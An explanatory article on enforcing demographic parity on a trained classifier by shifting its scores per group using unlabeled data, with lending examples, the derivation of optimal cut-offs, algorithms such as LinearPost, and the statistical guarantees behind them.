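# Enforcing demographic parity on a trained classifier with unlabeled data: methods and guarantees

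## What is demographic parity, and why can it be enforced without labels?

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for automated decisions. A decision rule satisfies it when each possible decision occurs at the same rate in every group, for example among women and among men.

Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers and approves each new applicant whom the model predicts will repay. Over a year, it approves 60% of applicants from one group and 35% from another. Demographic parity measures unfairness by this gap of 25 percentage points, whatever its cause. Auditors use similar figures. According to *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026), checks on equal-credit law in the United States typically compare acceptance and denial rates across protected classes.

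The bank can close the gap without building a new model. Several statistical methods shift the existing model's estimated probabilities separately for each group until the approval rates agree. To find the shifts, the bank needs records of who applied and which group each applicant belonged to, but not of who repaid.

### Scores, classifiers and risk

Three quantities describe each person. The features X are what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income and existing debts. The sensitive attribute S is the applicant's recorded group, coded as 1 or −1 when there are two groups. The outcome Y is the label the bank wants to predict, which takes one of K values. For the bank, K is 2 because a borrower either repays or does not. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) covers any number of labels and mentions hiring tools that give candidates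 one to five stars.

For a person with features x in group s, the true conditional probability of label k is

p_k(x, s) = P(Y = k | X = x, S = s).

The probability of outcome k for a person with features x in group s is the share of all people with those features in that group whose outcome is k. These probabilities are not known exactly, so a trained model estimates them. Each estimate is called a score and written p̂_k(x, s).

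A classifier g assigns one label to each pair (x, s). Its risk is the probability of a wrong prediction, R(g) = P(g(X, S) ≠ Y). The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible risk because it always picks the label with the highest true conditional probability given (x, s). An ordinary trained classifier picks the label with the highest score instead, so the bank approves an applicant when the score for repayment is at least one half.

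This procedure does not control how often each group receives each label. If repayment is more likely in one group, even the Bayes classifier will usually approve that group more often, so a better model won't fix the disparity. Denis and colleagues show this on simulated data in which one parameter sets how closely group membership is associated with the label. The Bayes classifier treats the groups alike when the parameter is one half and is completely unfair when it is zero or one.

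### Measuring unfairness

Denis and colleagues define the unfairness of a classifier as the largest gap between the two groups over all labels:

U(g) = max over k of | P(g(X, S) = k | S = 1) − P(g(X, S) = k | S = −1) |.

With two labels, the gap in approvals equals the gap in denials, so the bank's unfairness is 0.25. With more labels, the gaps can differ, and the unfairness is the largest of them. If a lender rates 50% of one group low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and the other group's shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, the gaps are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, and the unfairness is 0.20. One could instead add up the gaps, but Denis and colleagues prefer the maximum because it makes evaluation simpler.

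Exact parity means U(g) = 0. Since this can reduce accuracy considerably, the user may instead set a tolerance ε and accept any classifier with U(g) ≤ ε. Denis and colleagues concede that a chosen level of ε has no convincing interpretation, and cite the four-fifths rule as a convention that tolerates an unfairness of 0.2. That equivalence is rough, because the rule concerns the ratio of selection rates, not their difference. Rates of 50% and 40% just meet the rule but differ by only 0.1.

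The definition extends to more than two groups. The journal version, *Fairness guarantees in multi-class classification with demographic parity* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2024), covers sensitive attributes with several categories. For classifiers that return several candidate labels, *Set to Be Fair* (Cohen, Denis and Hebiri, 2025) compares each group's rate with the rate in the whole population.

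### Changing the data, the training or the output

A fairness constraint can be enforced at three stages. Pre-processing alters the data before training, in-processing builds the constraint into training, and post-processing changes the trained model's outputs without changing the model. The methods that shift scores are post-processing methods.

Much of the appeal of post-processing is practical. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that many other approaches require changes to a complex training pipeline or access to the raw data. A post-processor needs only the scores, so it also works on a model that the user bought or cannot afford to retrain.

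Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, report mixed evidence on whether post-processing reduces accuracy. Woodworth and co-authors constructed problems in which post-processing does worse than in-processing because the available models cannot represent the true conditional probabilities. On real data, however, Cruz and Hardt found that post-processing gave the better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

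### Why the outcome drops out

The formula for U(g) contains the features, the sensitive attribute and the classifier, but not Y. The quantity P(g(X, S) = k | S = s) is the share of group s that receives label k. To estimate it, the bank runs its classifier on a set of applications and counts the predictions in each group. If the classifier approves 2,400 of 4,000 applicants in a group, the estimated approval rate is 60%, whether those applicants later repay or default. The bank doesn't need outcomes for the correction either, because it can shift the scores, run the classifier again and recount. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) relies on this property in work on privacy, proposing to calibrate for demographic parity on a public dataset without outcomes.

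Denis and colleagues therefore work with two independent samples from the same population.

- The labeled sample holds n records of the form (X, S, Y). It trains the scores, with any method the user likes, such as a random forest.
- The unlabeled sample holds N records of the form (X, S). It gives the share of each group in the population and the size of the shifts.

The distribution of (X, S) describes who applies, and the distribution of Y given (X, S) describes what outcomes such people have. Together they fully describe the population. The unlabeled sample is used to learn the first distribution, and the labeled sample is used to learn the second.

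This matters for a lender because a loan may run for years before anyone can label it, and a rejected applicant never produces a repayment record. Each application, however, is a complete unlabeled record on the day it arrives.

Users who have only labeled data can split it and delete the outcomes from one part, though this leaves less data for training. Denis and colleagues instead used the same simulated records for both training and correction, and found that the corrected classifier could be even less fair than the uncorrected one. They attribute this to overfitting. The model was fitted to the outcomes of the people in its training set, so its scores for them differ systematically from its scores for other people, and shifts that balance the training set may not balance new data.

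"Unlabeled" here means only that Y is missing. Every record in the second sample must still include the sensitive attribute, because records without it can't be counted by group. The smaller group also limits the precision. If only 100 of 10,000 records come from a minority, the estimate of that group's approval rate has a standard error of about five percentage points when the rate is near one half. The classifier also needs the attribute for each decision, since the shift depends on the group. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) removes this last requirement by using a predictor of the sensitive attribute, which then has to be accurate.

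### Equal opportunity, where the outcome stays in

Other fairness criteria do involve the outcome. The best known is equal opportunity, which Hardt and co-authors proposed in 2016 as a remedy for what they saw as conceptual shortcomings of demographic parity. It compares true positive rates. For the bank, this means that among the applicants who would repay, the same share should get a loan in each group:

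TPR(1) = TPR(−1),

where TPR(s), the true positive rate in group s, is P(g(X, S) = 1 | Y = 1, S = s).

Counting approvals no longer settles the matter, because the bank has to know which applicants would have repaid. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, nevertheless found a way to calibrate equal opportunity on unlabeled data. They start from an identity. Write g = 1 for an approval and g = 0 for a denial, and let p₁ be the true conditional probability of repayment. Then

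TPR(s) = E[p₁(X, s) g(X, s) | S = s] / E[p₁(X, s) | S = s].

The numerator is the share of the group that the bank approves and that repays, and the denominator is the share that repays. The right-hand side contains p₁ instead of Y. Chzhen and co-authors replace p₁ with the score, which substitutes for the missing outcome.

A small invented example shows what this substitution does. Let a group consist of four equally common kinds of applicant.

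| Kind of applicant | Score for repayment | True conditional probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | approve |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | approve |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | deny |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | deny |

The true positive rate calculated from the scores is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2.0, or 75%. Calculated from the true conditional probabilities, it is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2.0, or 65%. More unlabeled records will not remove this ten-point error, because it comes from the scores and not from having too few records. The approval rate is 50% in both cases.

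The same dependence appears in Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the violation of equal opportunity. One part of the bound comes from sampling and shrinks as the unlabeled sample grows. The other part depends on the scores. For each group, it is twice the average distance between the score and the true conditional probability, divided by the group's rate of positive outcomes, so the same error in the scores raises the bound more when positive outcomes are rarer. They prove consistency, meaning that as the labeled and unlabeled samples grow, the violation tends to zero and the risk tends to that of the best classifier satisfying equal opportunity, provided the scores converge to the true conditional probabilities.

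In their experiments, the substitution worked well. With random forests on Adult, a census dataset, the correction cut the gap in true positive rates from 0.12 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.85. On a dataset about drug use, the gap fell from 0.29 to 0.04 and accuracy from 0.86 to 0.83. They also kept the labeled sample at a tenth of the data and increased the unlabeled sample from a tenth to eight tenths, which reduced the gap from 0.07 to 0.05 on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and from 0.06 to 0.04 on Adult. The gap shrank on both datasets, but the reductions are modest compared with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

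In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper (2019), reviewers welcomed the use of unlabeled data. One thought it might be orders of magnitude more plentiful than labeled data, but regretted that the theory was only asymptotic and gave no rate for how much each additional unlabeled record helps.

Equal opportunity can also be guaranteed without relying on good scores, but the calibration data must include outcomes. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, choose the threshold for each group from the sorted scores of people whose outcome was positive. To keep the gap below 0.05 with 95% probability, their formula requires at least 72 such people in each group. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, also calibrate on labeled records, and aim for a gap somewhat smaller than permitted to allow for sampling error.

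### What "distribution-free" means

Both guarantees are distribution-free, so they hold for any data distribution. Much of statistical theory needs assumptions that users can rarely check, such as features with thin tails or probabilities that vary smoothly with the features.

For demographic parity, Denis and colleagues prove a distribution-free bound with no outcomes in the calibration sample. Write ĝ for the corrected classifier. Its unfairness satisfies, on average over the samples,

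E[U(ĝ)] ≤ ε + C/√N,

where C depends only on the number of labels and the population share of the smaller group. The bound holds for any scores at all. It is weaker in one respect than what Hou and Zhang call finite-sample fairness, which requires the unfairness to stay below the tolerance itself with a stated probability. Here the classifier may overshoot by an amount that shrinks as N grows. Cohen and colleagues obtain guarantees of the same kind for classifiers that return several labels, and Charpentier and colleagues now use the same two-sample design for regression, where the prediction is a number.

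No such guarantee is possible for accuracy. Suppose the bank's scores are random numbers unrelated to repayment. The correction will still equalise the approval rates, because it can count approvals in the unlabeled sample and adjust them, but the bank will then be lending at random. The bank could not detect this from the unlabeled sample, which does not record who repaid. The accuracy bound that Denis and colleagues prove therefore includes the average distance between the scores and the true conditional probabilities, and adding unlabeled records does not reduce that distance.

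## What is the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity, and how is it computed?

Many classifiers satisfy demographic parity, including one that approves every applicant and one that tosses a coin for each. Among these, a bank wants the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. Denis and colleagues first find this classifier assuming the bank knows the true conditional probabilities. They then replace the quantities a real bank doesn't know with estimates, which gives a plug-in rule.

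### From a limit to a price

The task is to minimise the risk R(g) over all classifiers with U(g) ≤ ε. Write

G_k(g) = P(g(X, S) = k | S = 1) − P(g(X, S) = k | S = −1)

for the gap in how often the two groups receive label k. The tolerance sets two limits for each label: G_k(g) can be at most ε and at least −ε.

These limits make the problem awkward because they link everybody's decisions. Whether the bank can afford to approve one applicant depends on how many others in the same group it approves. The method of Lagrange multipliers removes the link by replacing each limit with a price. For non-negative numbers λ_k1 and λ_k2, the multipliers, the Lagrangian is

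L(g) = R(g) + Σ_k λ_k1 [G_k(g) − ε] + Σ_k λ_k2 [−G_k(g) − ε].

L(g) increases in proportion to the amount by which the classifier g exceeds a limit, and decreases when g stays within one. With the multipliers at their optimal values, L(g) is the fair-risk of g.

Suppose the multipliers are fixed. Label k is correct for a person with features x in group s with probability p_k(x, s), and group s makes up a share π_s of the population. Giving that person label k also raises the rate of label k in group s, which changes the charge by an amount proportional to s(λ_k1 − λ_k2). Write δ_k for the difference λ_k1 − λ_k2. Collecting the terms gives

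L(g) = 1 − Σ_s E[ π_s p_g(X, s) − s δ_g | S = s ] − ε Σ_k (λ_k1 + λ_k2),

where the subscript g stands for whichever label the classifier gives to the person. No term involves two people at once any more. To make L as small as possible, the bank can go through the population person by person and pick the label for which the expression in square brackets is largest. The optimal rule is therefore

g*(x, s) = the label k that maximises π_s p_k(x, s) − s(λ_k1 − λ_k2).

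If group 1 would otherwise receive label k too often, δ_k is positive, and the rule lowers the score of label k for group 1 and raises it for group −1.

For example, a lender might assign three risk ratings to applicants from two equally large groups, with shifts δ_k of 0.05 for "low", −0.01 for "medium" and −0.04 for "high". Two applicants, one from each group, both have true conditional probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three ratings. For the applicant from group 1, the adjusted values are 0.150, 0.185 and 0.165, so the rating is "medium". For the applicant from group −1, they are 0.250, 0.165 and 0.085, so the rating is "low".

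### Finding the multipliers

The rule is only useful with the right multipliers. To find them, put the rule back into L. What remains is 1 − H, where

H(λ) = Σ_s E[ max over k of { π_s p_k(X, s) − s(λ_k1 − λ_k2) } | S = s ] + ε Σ_k (λ_k1 + λ_k2).

For any non-negative multipliers, 1 − H is a lower bound on the risk of every classifier within the tolerance, because the total penalty on such a classifier is never positive. The best multipliers give the highest lower bound, so they minimise H. This minimisation is manageable because H is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

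The slope of H explains why its minimiser produces a fair classifier. Raise λ_k1 by a tiny amount. The adjusted value of label k falls by that amount for everyone in group 1 who has the label, and rises by it for everyone in group −1 who has it. The last term of H rises by ε times the amount. The slope is therefore

ε − G_k(g*) in the direction of λ_k1, and ε + G_k(g*) in the direction of λ_k2.

At a minimum of H, the slope is zero wherever the multiplier is positive. Where the multiplier is zero, the slope can't be negative, because increasing the multiplier slightly would then lower H. This leaves three possibilities for each label.

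- If λ_k1 is positive, the gap is exactly ε, and group 1 receives the label more often.
- If λ_k2 is positive, the gap is exactly −ε, and group −1 receives it more often.
- If both are zero, the gap lies somewhere between −ε and ε.

If ε is above zero, the two multipliers for a label can't both be positive, because the gap would have to equal both ε and −ε. The classifier is within the tolerance in all three cases.

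The classifier g* also has the lowest risk of all classifiers within the tolerance. Let g be any such classifier. Its risk is at least its fair-risk, because the net penalty added to its risk is at most zero. Its fair-risk is at least that of g*, because g* minimises the fair-risk. The fair-risk of g* equals its risk, because a multiplier is positive only where the gap is exactly at the limit, which makes the penalty zero. So R(g) ≥ R(g*).

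Denis and colleagues distinguish two cases for the classifier as a whole. If the Bayes classifier is already within the tolerance ε, all multipliers are zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the optimal classifier has an unfairness of exactly ε, so the bank gains no accuracy by making it fairer than the tolerance requires.

Under exact parity, the ε term disappears and only the differences δ_k matter. These can be positive or negative, so the bank minimises over K unrestricted numbers instead of 2K non-negative ones. Adding the same constant to all K numbers doesn't change any decision, because it shifts every label's adjusted value equally.

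### The assumption of no ties

The slope argument assumes that almost no one is exactly tied between two labels. If many people were, a tiny change in a multiplier would switch all their labels at once, and the gap could jump from above the upper tolerance limit to below the lower one.

Denis and colleagues rule this out with a continuity assumption. In each group, and for each pair of labels k and j, the difference p_k(X, s) − p_j(X, s) must take any single value with probability zero. With two labels, this means only that no positive share of the applicants in a group has exactly the same probability of repayment.

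With three labels, it isn't enough to check each probability separately. The assumption concerns the differences between probabilities because the rule compares labels in pairs. Suppose "low" and "medium" always have the same probability, and this probability varies continuously from person to person. Then no single value of either probability is common, but the difference between them is zero for everybody. If one of the two is shifted slightly, all the applicants for whom both ratings are more likely than "high" move at once.

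### Two labels: one cut-off per group

For the bank, the label is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Since the two probabilities add up to one, comparing the adjusted values reduces the rule to a cut-off on the probability of repayment. Approve when

p_1(x, s) ≥ 1/2 + s δ / (2π_s), with δ = δ_1 − δ_0.

The usual cut-off of one half moves up in one group and down in the other, and a single number δ determines both moves.

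In an example population, groups A and B are equally large. The true conditional probability of repayment is uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1 in A, coded as s = 1, and between 0 and 0.8 in B. Because each group makes up half the population, the cut-offs are 0.5 + δ in A and 0.5 − δ in B.

With the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves the part of A between 0.5 and 1, which is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5% of the group. In B it approves 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, so the unfairness is 0.25. Approving an applicant with probability p is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and rejecting one is a mistake with probability p. Averaging these error probabilities over either group gives a risk of 0.2875.

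For exact parity, 0.5 − δ must equal 0.3 + δ, so δ is 0.1. The bank now refuses applicants from A with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6, and accepts applicants from B with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.5. If the bank tolerates an unfairness of 0.10, a shift of 0.06 is enough.

| Tolerance | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.2875 |
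| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 55% | 45% | 0.2920 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 0.3000 |

Expected mistakes rise faster as the gap narrows. Among 10,000 applicants, closing the first 15 points of the gap adds 45 expected mistakes, and closing the last 10 points adds another 80. This happens because the decisions reversed first are those with repayment probabilities closest to 0.5, which add the fewest expected mistakes. Refusing an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.51 adds 0.02 expected mistakes, since the bank is now wrong with probability 0.51 instead of 0.49. Refusing an applicant at 0.60 adds 0.20.

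A shift of δ thus reverses the decision for everyone between 0.5 and 0.5 + δ in group A, a share of δ/0.8. The added mistakes range from zero at one end to 2δ at the other, so they average δ. Multiplying gives an increase of δ²/0.8 in A. The increase in B is the same, so the whole risk is

R = 0.2875 + 1.25 δ².

Doubling the shift quadruples the loss in accuracy. The exact formula depends on the uniform distributions, but for small shifts the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the shift whenever the share of applicants near the cut-off is roughly constant.

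A small reduction in the tolerance also raises the risk by the multiplier δ times that reduction. The gap here is 0.25 − 2.5δ, so δ is 0.1 at exact parity, and removing the last percentage point of the gap adds about ten mistakes per 10,000 applicants. At a tolerance of 0.10, δ is 0.06, and removing a percentage point adds about six.

One can start from the multiplier instead of the tolerance. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) fixes the adjustment to the threshold and treats the resulting unfairness as a function of it. In the lending example, varying δ from 0 to 0.1 traces the entire trade-off between risk and unfairness. The paper credits Zeng and co-authors with characterising the optimal fair classifier.

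### Groups of unequal size, and more than two groups

Because the cut-off formula divides by π_s, the smaller group's cut-off moves further. Suppose the distributions stay the same, but A makes up 80% of applicants and B 20%. Exact parity still requires the two moves to add up to 0.2, but the move in B is now four times as large as in A. The cut-offs are therefore 0.54 for A and 0.34 for B, and the bank approves 57.5% of each group, which is closer to the majority's old rate of 62.5% than to the minority's 37.5%.

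Dividing the adjustment this way gives the lowest risk that parity allows, 0.2955. Moving both cut-offs by 0.1 would also achieve parity, but at a risk of 0.3000. One percentage point of B's approval rate involves a quarter as many people as one percentage point of A's, so the bank can reverse decisions in B that each add more expected error, for the same increase in overall risk. At the optimum, changing either group's approval rate by another percentage point would add the same amount to the overall risk. The extra mistakes fall mainly on the smaller group, whose error rate rises from 28.75% to 31.95%, while the majority's rises only to 28.95%.

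With several groups, one number per label is no longer enough. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the optimal two-label rule for this case, writing exact parity as one equation fewer than there are groups. A formula for any number of labels follows from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, who compare each group's rate with the rate in the whole population. Give label k a multiplier λ_{k,a} for every group a, which may be positive or negative. When the classifier knows the person's group s, their rule picks the label that maximises

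p_k(x, s) + Σ_a λ_{k,a} − λ_{k,s}/π_s.

The correction is still a constant added to each probability, and it still depends only on the label and the group.

### Fitting the rule to data

Denis and colleagues fit the plug-in version of the rule in five steps.

1. Train the scores p̂_k on the labeled sample.
2. Add to every score an independent random number ζ, drawn uniformly between 0 and u. They use u = 0.00001, or one thousandth of a percentage point.
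3. Count the members of each group in the unlabeled sample. This gives the group sizes N_s and the estimated shares π̂_s.
4. Find the non-negative multipliers that minimise the sample version of H,

 Ĥ(λ) = Σ_s (1/N_s) Σ_i max over k of { π̂_s [p̂_k(X_i, s) + ζ_ik] − s(λ_k1 − λ_k2) } + ε Σ_k (λ_k1 + λ_k2),

 where i runs over the unlabeled records of group s.
5. For a new person, draw fresh noise ζ_k and return the label that maximises π̂_s [p̂_k(x, s) + ζ_k] − s(λ̂_k1 − λ̂_k2).

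Only the first step uses outcomes. The noise added in the second step ensures that the scores satisfy the no-ties condition, whatever model produced them. The parity guarantee relies on the scores meeting this condition because the fitted rule uses them instead of the true probabilities.

The fourth step amounts to matching counts. Suppose the unlabeled sample has five applicants from each group and the bank wants exact parity. Ignoring the noise, the repayment scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.57 and 0.30 in group A, and 0.70, 0.60, 0.44, 0.30 and 0.10 in group B. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves four applicants from A and two from B.

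As δ rises from zero, the slope of Ĥ is at first −0.4, the difference between B's approval rate and A's. When δ passes 0.06, the cut-off in B drops below 0.44 and a third applicant from B gets a loan, so the slope becomes −0.2. When δ passes 0.07, the cut-off in A rises above 0.57 and one applicant from A no longer gets a loan. Both groups now have three approvals, so the slope is zero and Ĥ is at its minimum. Ĥ stays flat until δ reaches 0.20, so any δ between 0.07 and 0.20 gives the same decisions on the sample.

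According to the scores, reversing these decisions also adds the fewest expected mistakes. Approving the applicant who scored 0.44 adds 0.12 expected mistakes, and refusing the one who scored 0.57 adds 0.14. In a large sample, the steps are tiny and the flat stretch is usually short.

### Smoothing the minimisation

Because Ĥ contains a maximum over labels, its graph has a kink wherever a record switches from one label to another. Standard optimisers work better on smooth functions. Denis and colleagues therefore replace the largest adjusted value with a weighted average of all of them. If the adjusted values for one record are a_1, ..., a_K, label k gets the weight

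exp(a_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(a_j/τ).

This average is the soft-max, and its temperature τ controls how strongly the largest value dominates. As τ approaches zero, the average approaches the maximum. They set τ to 0.005, which in their experience gives accurate results while staying close to the original problem. They then minimise the smoothed function by sequential quadratic programming, a method for smooth problems with constraints.

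In the lending example with equal groups, the adjusted values of approval and denial differ by the applicant's distance from the cut-off. At this temperature, an applicant 0.01 above the cut-off counts as about 88% approved and 12% denied, and one 0.05 above counts as more than 99.99% approved. The smoothing therefore affects only applicants very near a cut-off, and only while the bank fits the multipliers, because the final classifier uses the ordinary maximum.

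One drawback is that this weighted average isn't exactly convex. As one label falls behind another, the average first dips slightly below the maximum and then climbs back towards it. At a temperature of 0.005 the dip for two labels is at most about 0.0014, so it is unlikely to cause much trouble. Zhang and colleagues avoid it altogether with a different smooth replacement,

τ log Σ_k exp(a_k/τ),

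which is convex. It arises when they add a reward for randomness to the original problem, in the form of an entropy term. Their classifier then also draws its label at random, with the soft-max weights as probabilities. This goes further than smoothing the computation, since an applicant slightly above the cut-off has a real chance of refusal.

Denis and colleagues mention cross-entropy optimisation as another option. It samples candidate multipliers, keeps the good ones and samples again around them, so it can work on Ĥ without smoothing out the kinks. They found the method precise, but its computing time grows much faster with the number of labels than smoothing's does.

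In their paper on regression, Chzhen and colleagues minimise a smooth convex function with stochastic methods, which use a few unlabeled records at a time. They present this as suitable for records that arrive one after another, and for classification with several labels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent wasn't enough for their analysis because they needed precise control over the size of the gradient. The slope of H shows why that size matters. It measures how far each group's rate is from where it should be, so multipliers that bring H close to its minimum still leave sizeable unfairness if the slope there is sizeable.

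### LinearPost: the same rule from a linear program

Xian and Zhao derive a rule of the same form in a different way. Their algorithm, LinearPost, starts from a table with one row for each unlabeled record and one column for each label, where each entry is the probability of giving that person that label. The average risk and each group's rate for each label are weighted sums of these entries. Minimising the risk under parity is therefore a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Software can solve such problems exactly, even with kinks.

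For each label, the program has an extra variable for a central rate, and the constraints require every group's rate to lie within ε/2 of it. In the lending example with a tolerance of 0.10, the central approval rate is 50% and the groups' rates are 55% and 45%. With five groups, this takes five comparisons per label, instead of the ten needed to compare every pair.

The solved table covers only the people in the unlabeled sample, so it can't be used to classify new applicants. Xian and Zhao therefore keep the program's dual values, which are the same multipliers as before and measure how much the lowest achievable risk would change if a constraint were slightly looser. Dividing each multiplier by its group's share and reversing the sign gives an offset w_{k,s} for each label and group. When the classifier takes each person's group as an input, the complete procedure is as follows.

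1. Train the scores without any fairness constraint, and take 1 − p̂_k(x, s) as the estimated risk of giving label k to a person.
2. Add independent noise ξ_k, drawn uniformly between −σ and σ, to each estimated risk.
3. Solve the linear program on the unlabeled sample and compute the offsets from its dual values.
4. For a new person, return the label with the smallest value of 1 − p̂_k(x, s) + ξ_k + w_{k,s}.

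With two groups, the offset w_{k,s} corresponds to sδ_k/π_s in the rule of Denis and colleagues, so the two methods have the same target classifier. They differ mainly in how they compute it. LinearPost needs no temperature, but its program grows with the sample. On ACSIncome, a census dataset, Xian and Zhao used 7% of about 1.66 million records for the correction, with five income brackets as labels, which gives a table of about 580,000 entries. They solved their programs with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. If the classifier takes the group as input and the sensitive attribute is race with five groups, only 25 offsets remain from such a table.

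LinearPost also handles equal opportunity and equalized odds, a stricter criterion that compares error rates as well, but both require predictions about the outcome.

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) had already described the lowest risk under parity for any number of groups and labels. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least transport cost. Each group has its own distribution of probabilities over the labels, and parity requires the bank to turn all of these into one common distribution of decisions. The lowest risk is the minimum transport cost of doing so. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, compared this method with the one by Denis and colleagues before choosing which to extend, and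 judged the latter simpler to analyze statistically and more efficient to compute.

Neither LinearPost nor the method of Denis and colleagues produces scores that the bank can later use with a different cut-off and still rely on for parity. If the bank decided to lend less and raised both cut-offs by 0.1, both approval rates in the lending example would fall to 37.5%, but they would stay equal only because both distributions are flat. As Xian and Zhao point out, parity generally doesn't hold after such a change, and the user has to fit the correction again.

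### When the noise decides

The added noise seems to do little harm. Xian and Zhao show that noise of size σ raises the risk by at most Kσ/2, where K is the number of labels. They set σ to 0.0001 times the average of each person's largest estimated risk, which with two labels means at most one extra mistake in 10,000 decisions. Charpentier and colleagues, who also add noise, in regression, note that it can be arbitrarily small when the scores have no ties, so its effect on predictions is negligible.

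Many models do produce ties. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of leaves and gives everyone in a leaf the same score. Suppose a tree produces the following scores in two groups of equal size.

| Group | Score | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 30% |
| A | 0.55 | 40% |
| A | 0.30 | 30% |
| B | 0.70 | 45% |
| B | 0.35 | 55% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves 70% of A and 45% of B. If it raises the cut-off in A just above 0.55, approvals in A drop to 30%, and no cut-off gives 45%. Without a lottery, this bank can achieve exact parity only by approving everyone or no one.

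With the noise, the fitted cut-off in A is extremely close to 0.55, at the point where 37.5% of the people in the middle leaf fall above it. Group A's approval rate is then 30% plus 15%, or 45%, which matches B's. But two applicants with identical records can now receive different decisions because one drew noise of 0.000008 and the other 0.000003. This lottery applies to everyone in the middle leaf, who make up 40% of group A, and a smaller u reduces the noise without reducing that share.

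Singer and colleagues make the lottery explicit. They work with labels from several human annotators, where ties are unavoidable. If three annotators vote yes or no and the score is the share of yes votes, only four scores are possible. Their version of the two-label rule therefore drops the no-ties assumption. It keeps the cut-off 1/2 + sδ/(2π_s), approving everyone above it and refusing everyone below it. People exactly at the cut-off are approved with a probability ω_s calculated for their group. In the example, ω is 0.375 for the middle leaf of A. Adding noise produces nearly the same decisions, but an explicit ω lets the bank see how many people face a lottery and at what odds.

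Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several labels. When labels tie for the highest adjusted value, an optimal classifier can choose among them at random.

Xian and Zhao acknowledge that people with the same features may receive different predictions, and that this could seem unfair to them. They suggest removing the noise and accepting approximate parity. In the tree example, this is worse than the lottery for both accuracy and parity. Refusing everyone in the middle leaf adds 200 expected mistakes per 10,000 applicants and still leaves a gap of 15 points, now in favour of B. The lottery adds 125 expected mistakes and closes the gap.

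Hardt and co-authors randomise more widely to enforce equalized odds. They set two cut-offs per group and assign labels at random, with a fixed probability, to everyone whose score falls between them. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that everyone in this band has the same chance regardless of their score, and that people with nearly equal scores on either side of a cut-off are treated differently. The first objection applies less to the noise used for demographic parity, which only decides between people in the same group whose scores are practically equal, so a person with a clearly higher score never gets a worse result than someone in that group with a lower one. The second objection still applies, as it does to any classifier with a cut-off.

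The bank can also reduce the role of chance. It could draw the noise once for each applicant and store it, so that nobody gains by applying again. It could train a model with finer scores. Or it could break ties with a second score based on the applicant's features, since the parity argument requires only that ties be rare. Two applicants from the same group with identical features would then always receive the same answer. This works only if the second score varies enough within each leaf, and the bank would have to justify using that score to decide who gets the loan.

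## Why does the parity guarantee hold for any data and any scores?

The fitting procedure equalises the groups' rates in the unlabeled sample, but the bank will use the classifier on people outside that sample. Denis and colleagues prove that parity carries over to them, for any data distribution and any scores, up to a small error:

E[U(ĝ)] ≤ ε + C/√N,

where C depends only on the number of labels and the smaller group's share. Quadrupling the unlabeled sample halves the second term.

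In the lending example, repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B. Suppose a programming error reverses the scores, so that the model reports 1 − p for an applicant whose repayment probability is p. The fitted cut-offs are then near 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, and the bank still approves about half of each group. It now approves the applicants it should refuse, which raises its risk from 0.30 to 0.70, but its unfairness is as close to zero as it would be with perfect scores.

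### Matching the rates in the sample

The proof starts at the minimum of Ĥ, the function the bank minimises to find the multipliers. For each label, Ĥ has two slopes, ε minus the gap and ε plus the gap, where the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of receiving that label in the unlabeled sample. If Ĥ were smooth at its minimum, every gap would lie between −ε and ε.

However, Ĥ has kinks, and its minimum may lie on one. Suppose the bank wants exact parity and has five applicants from A and four from B. The approval rate in A is a multiple of 0.2 and the rate in B is a multiple of 0.25, so the rates can be equal only at zero or one. The bank might approve three of the five and two of the four, which leaves a gap of 0.10. If A's cut-off rises past one of the three approved applicants, the gap becomes −0.10. The minimum of Ĥ lies where that applicant is exactly on the cut-off.

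What remains of the gap can't exceed the share of tied records, and this share is small. A record in group s ties between labels k and j only if the difference between its two scores equals one particular number, which the multipliers determine. Because of the added noise, no two records have the same difference. At most one record can therefore tie label k with each of the other K − 1 labels, which is a share of (K − 1)/N_s. Allowing for ties in both groups, Denis and colleagues find that the gap in the sample is at most

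ε + 2(K − 1)/N_min,

where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the unlabeled sample. With two labels and 1,000 people in each group, the extra term is 0.002.

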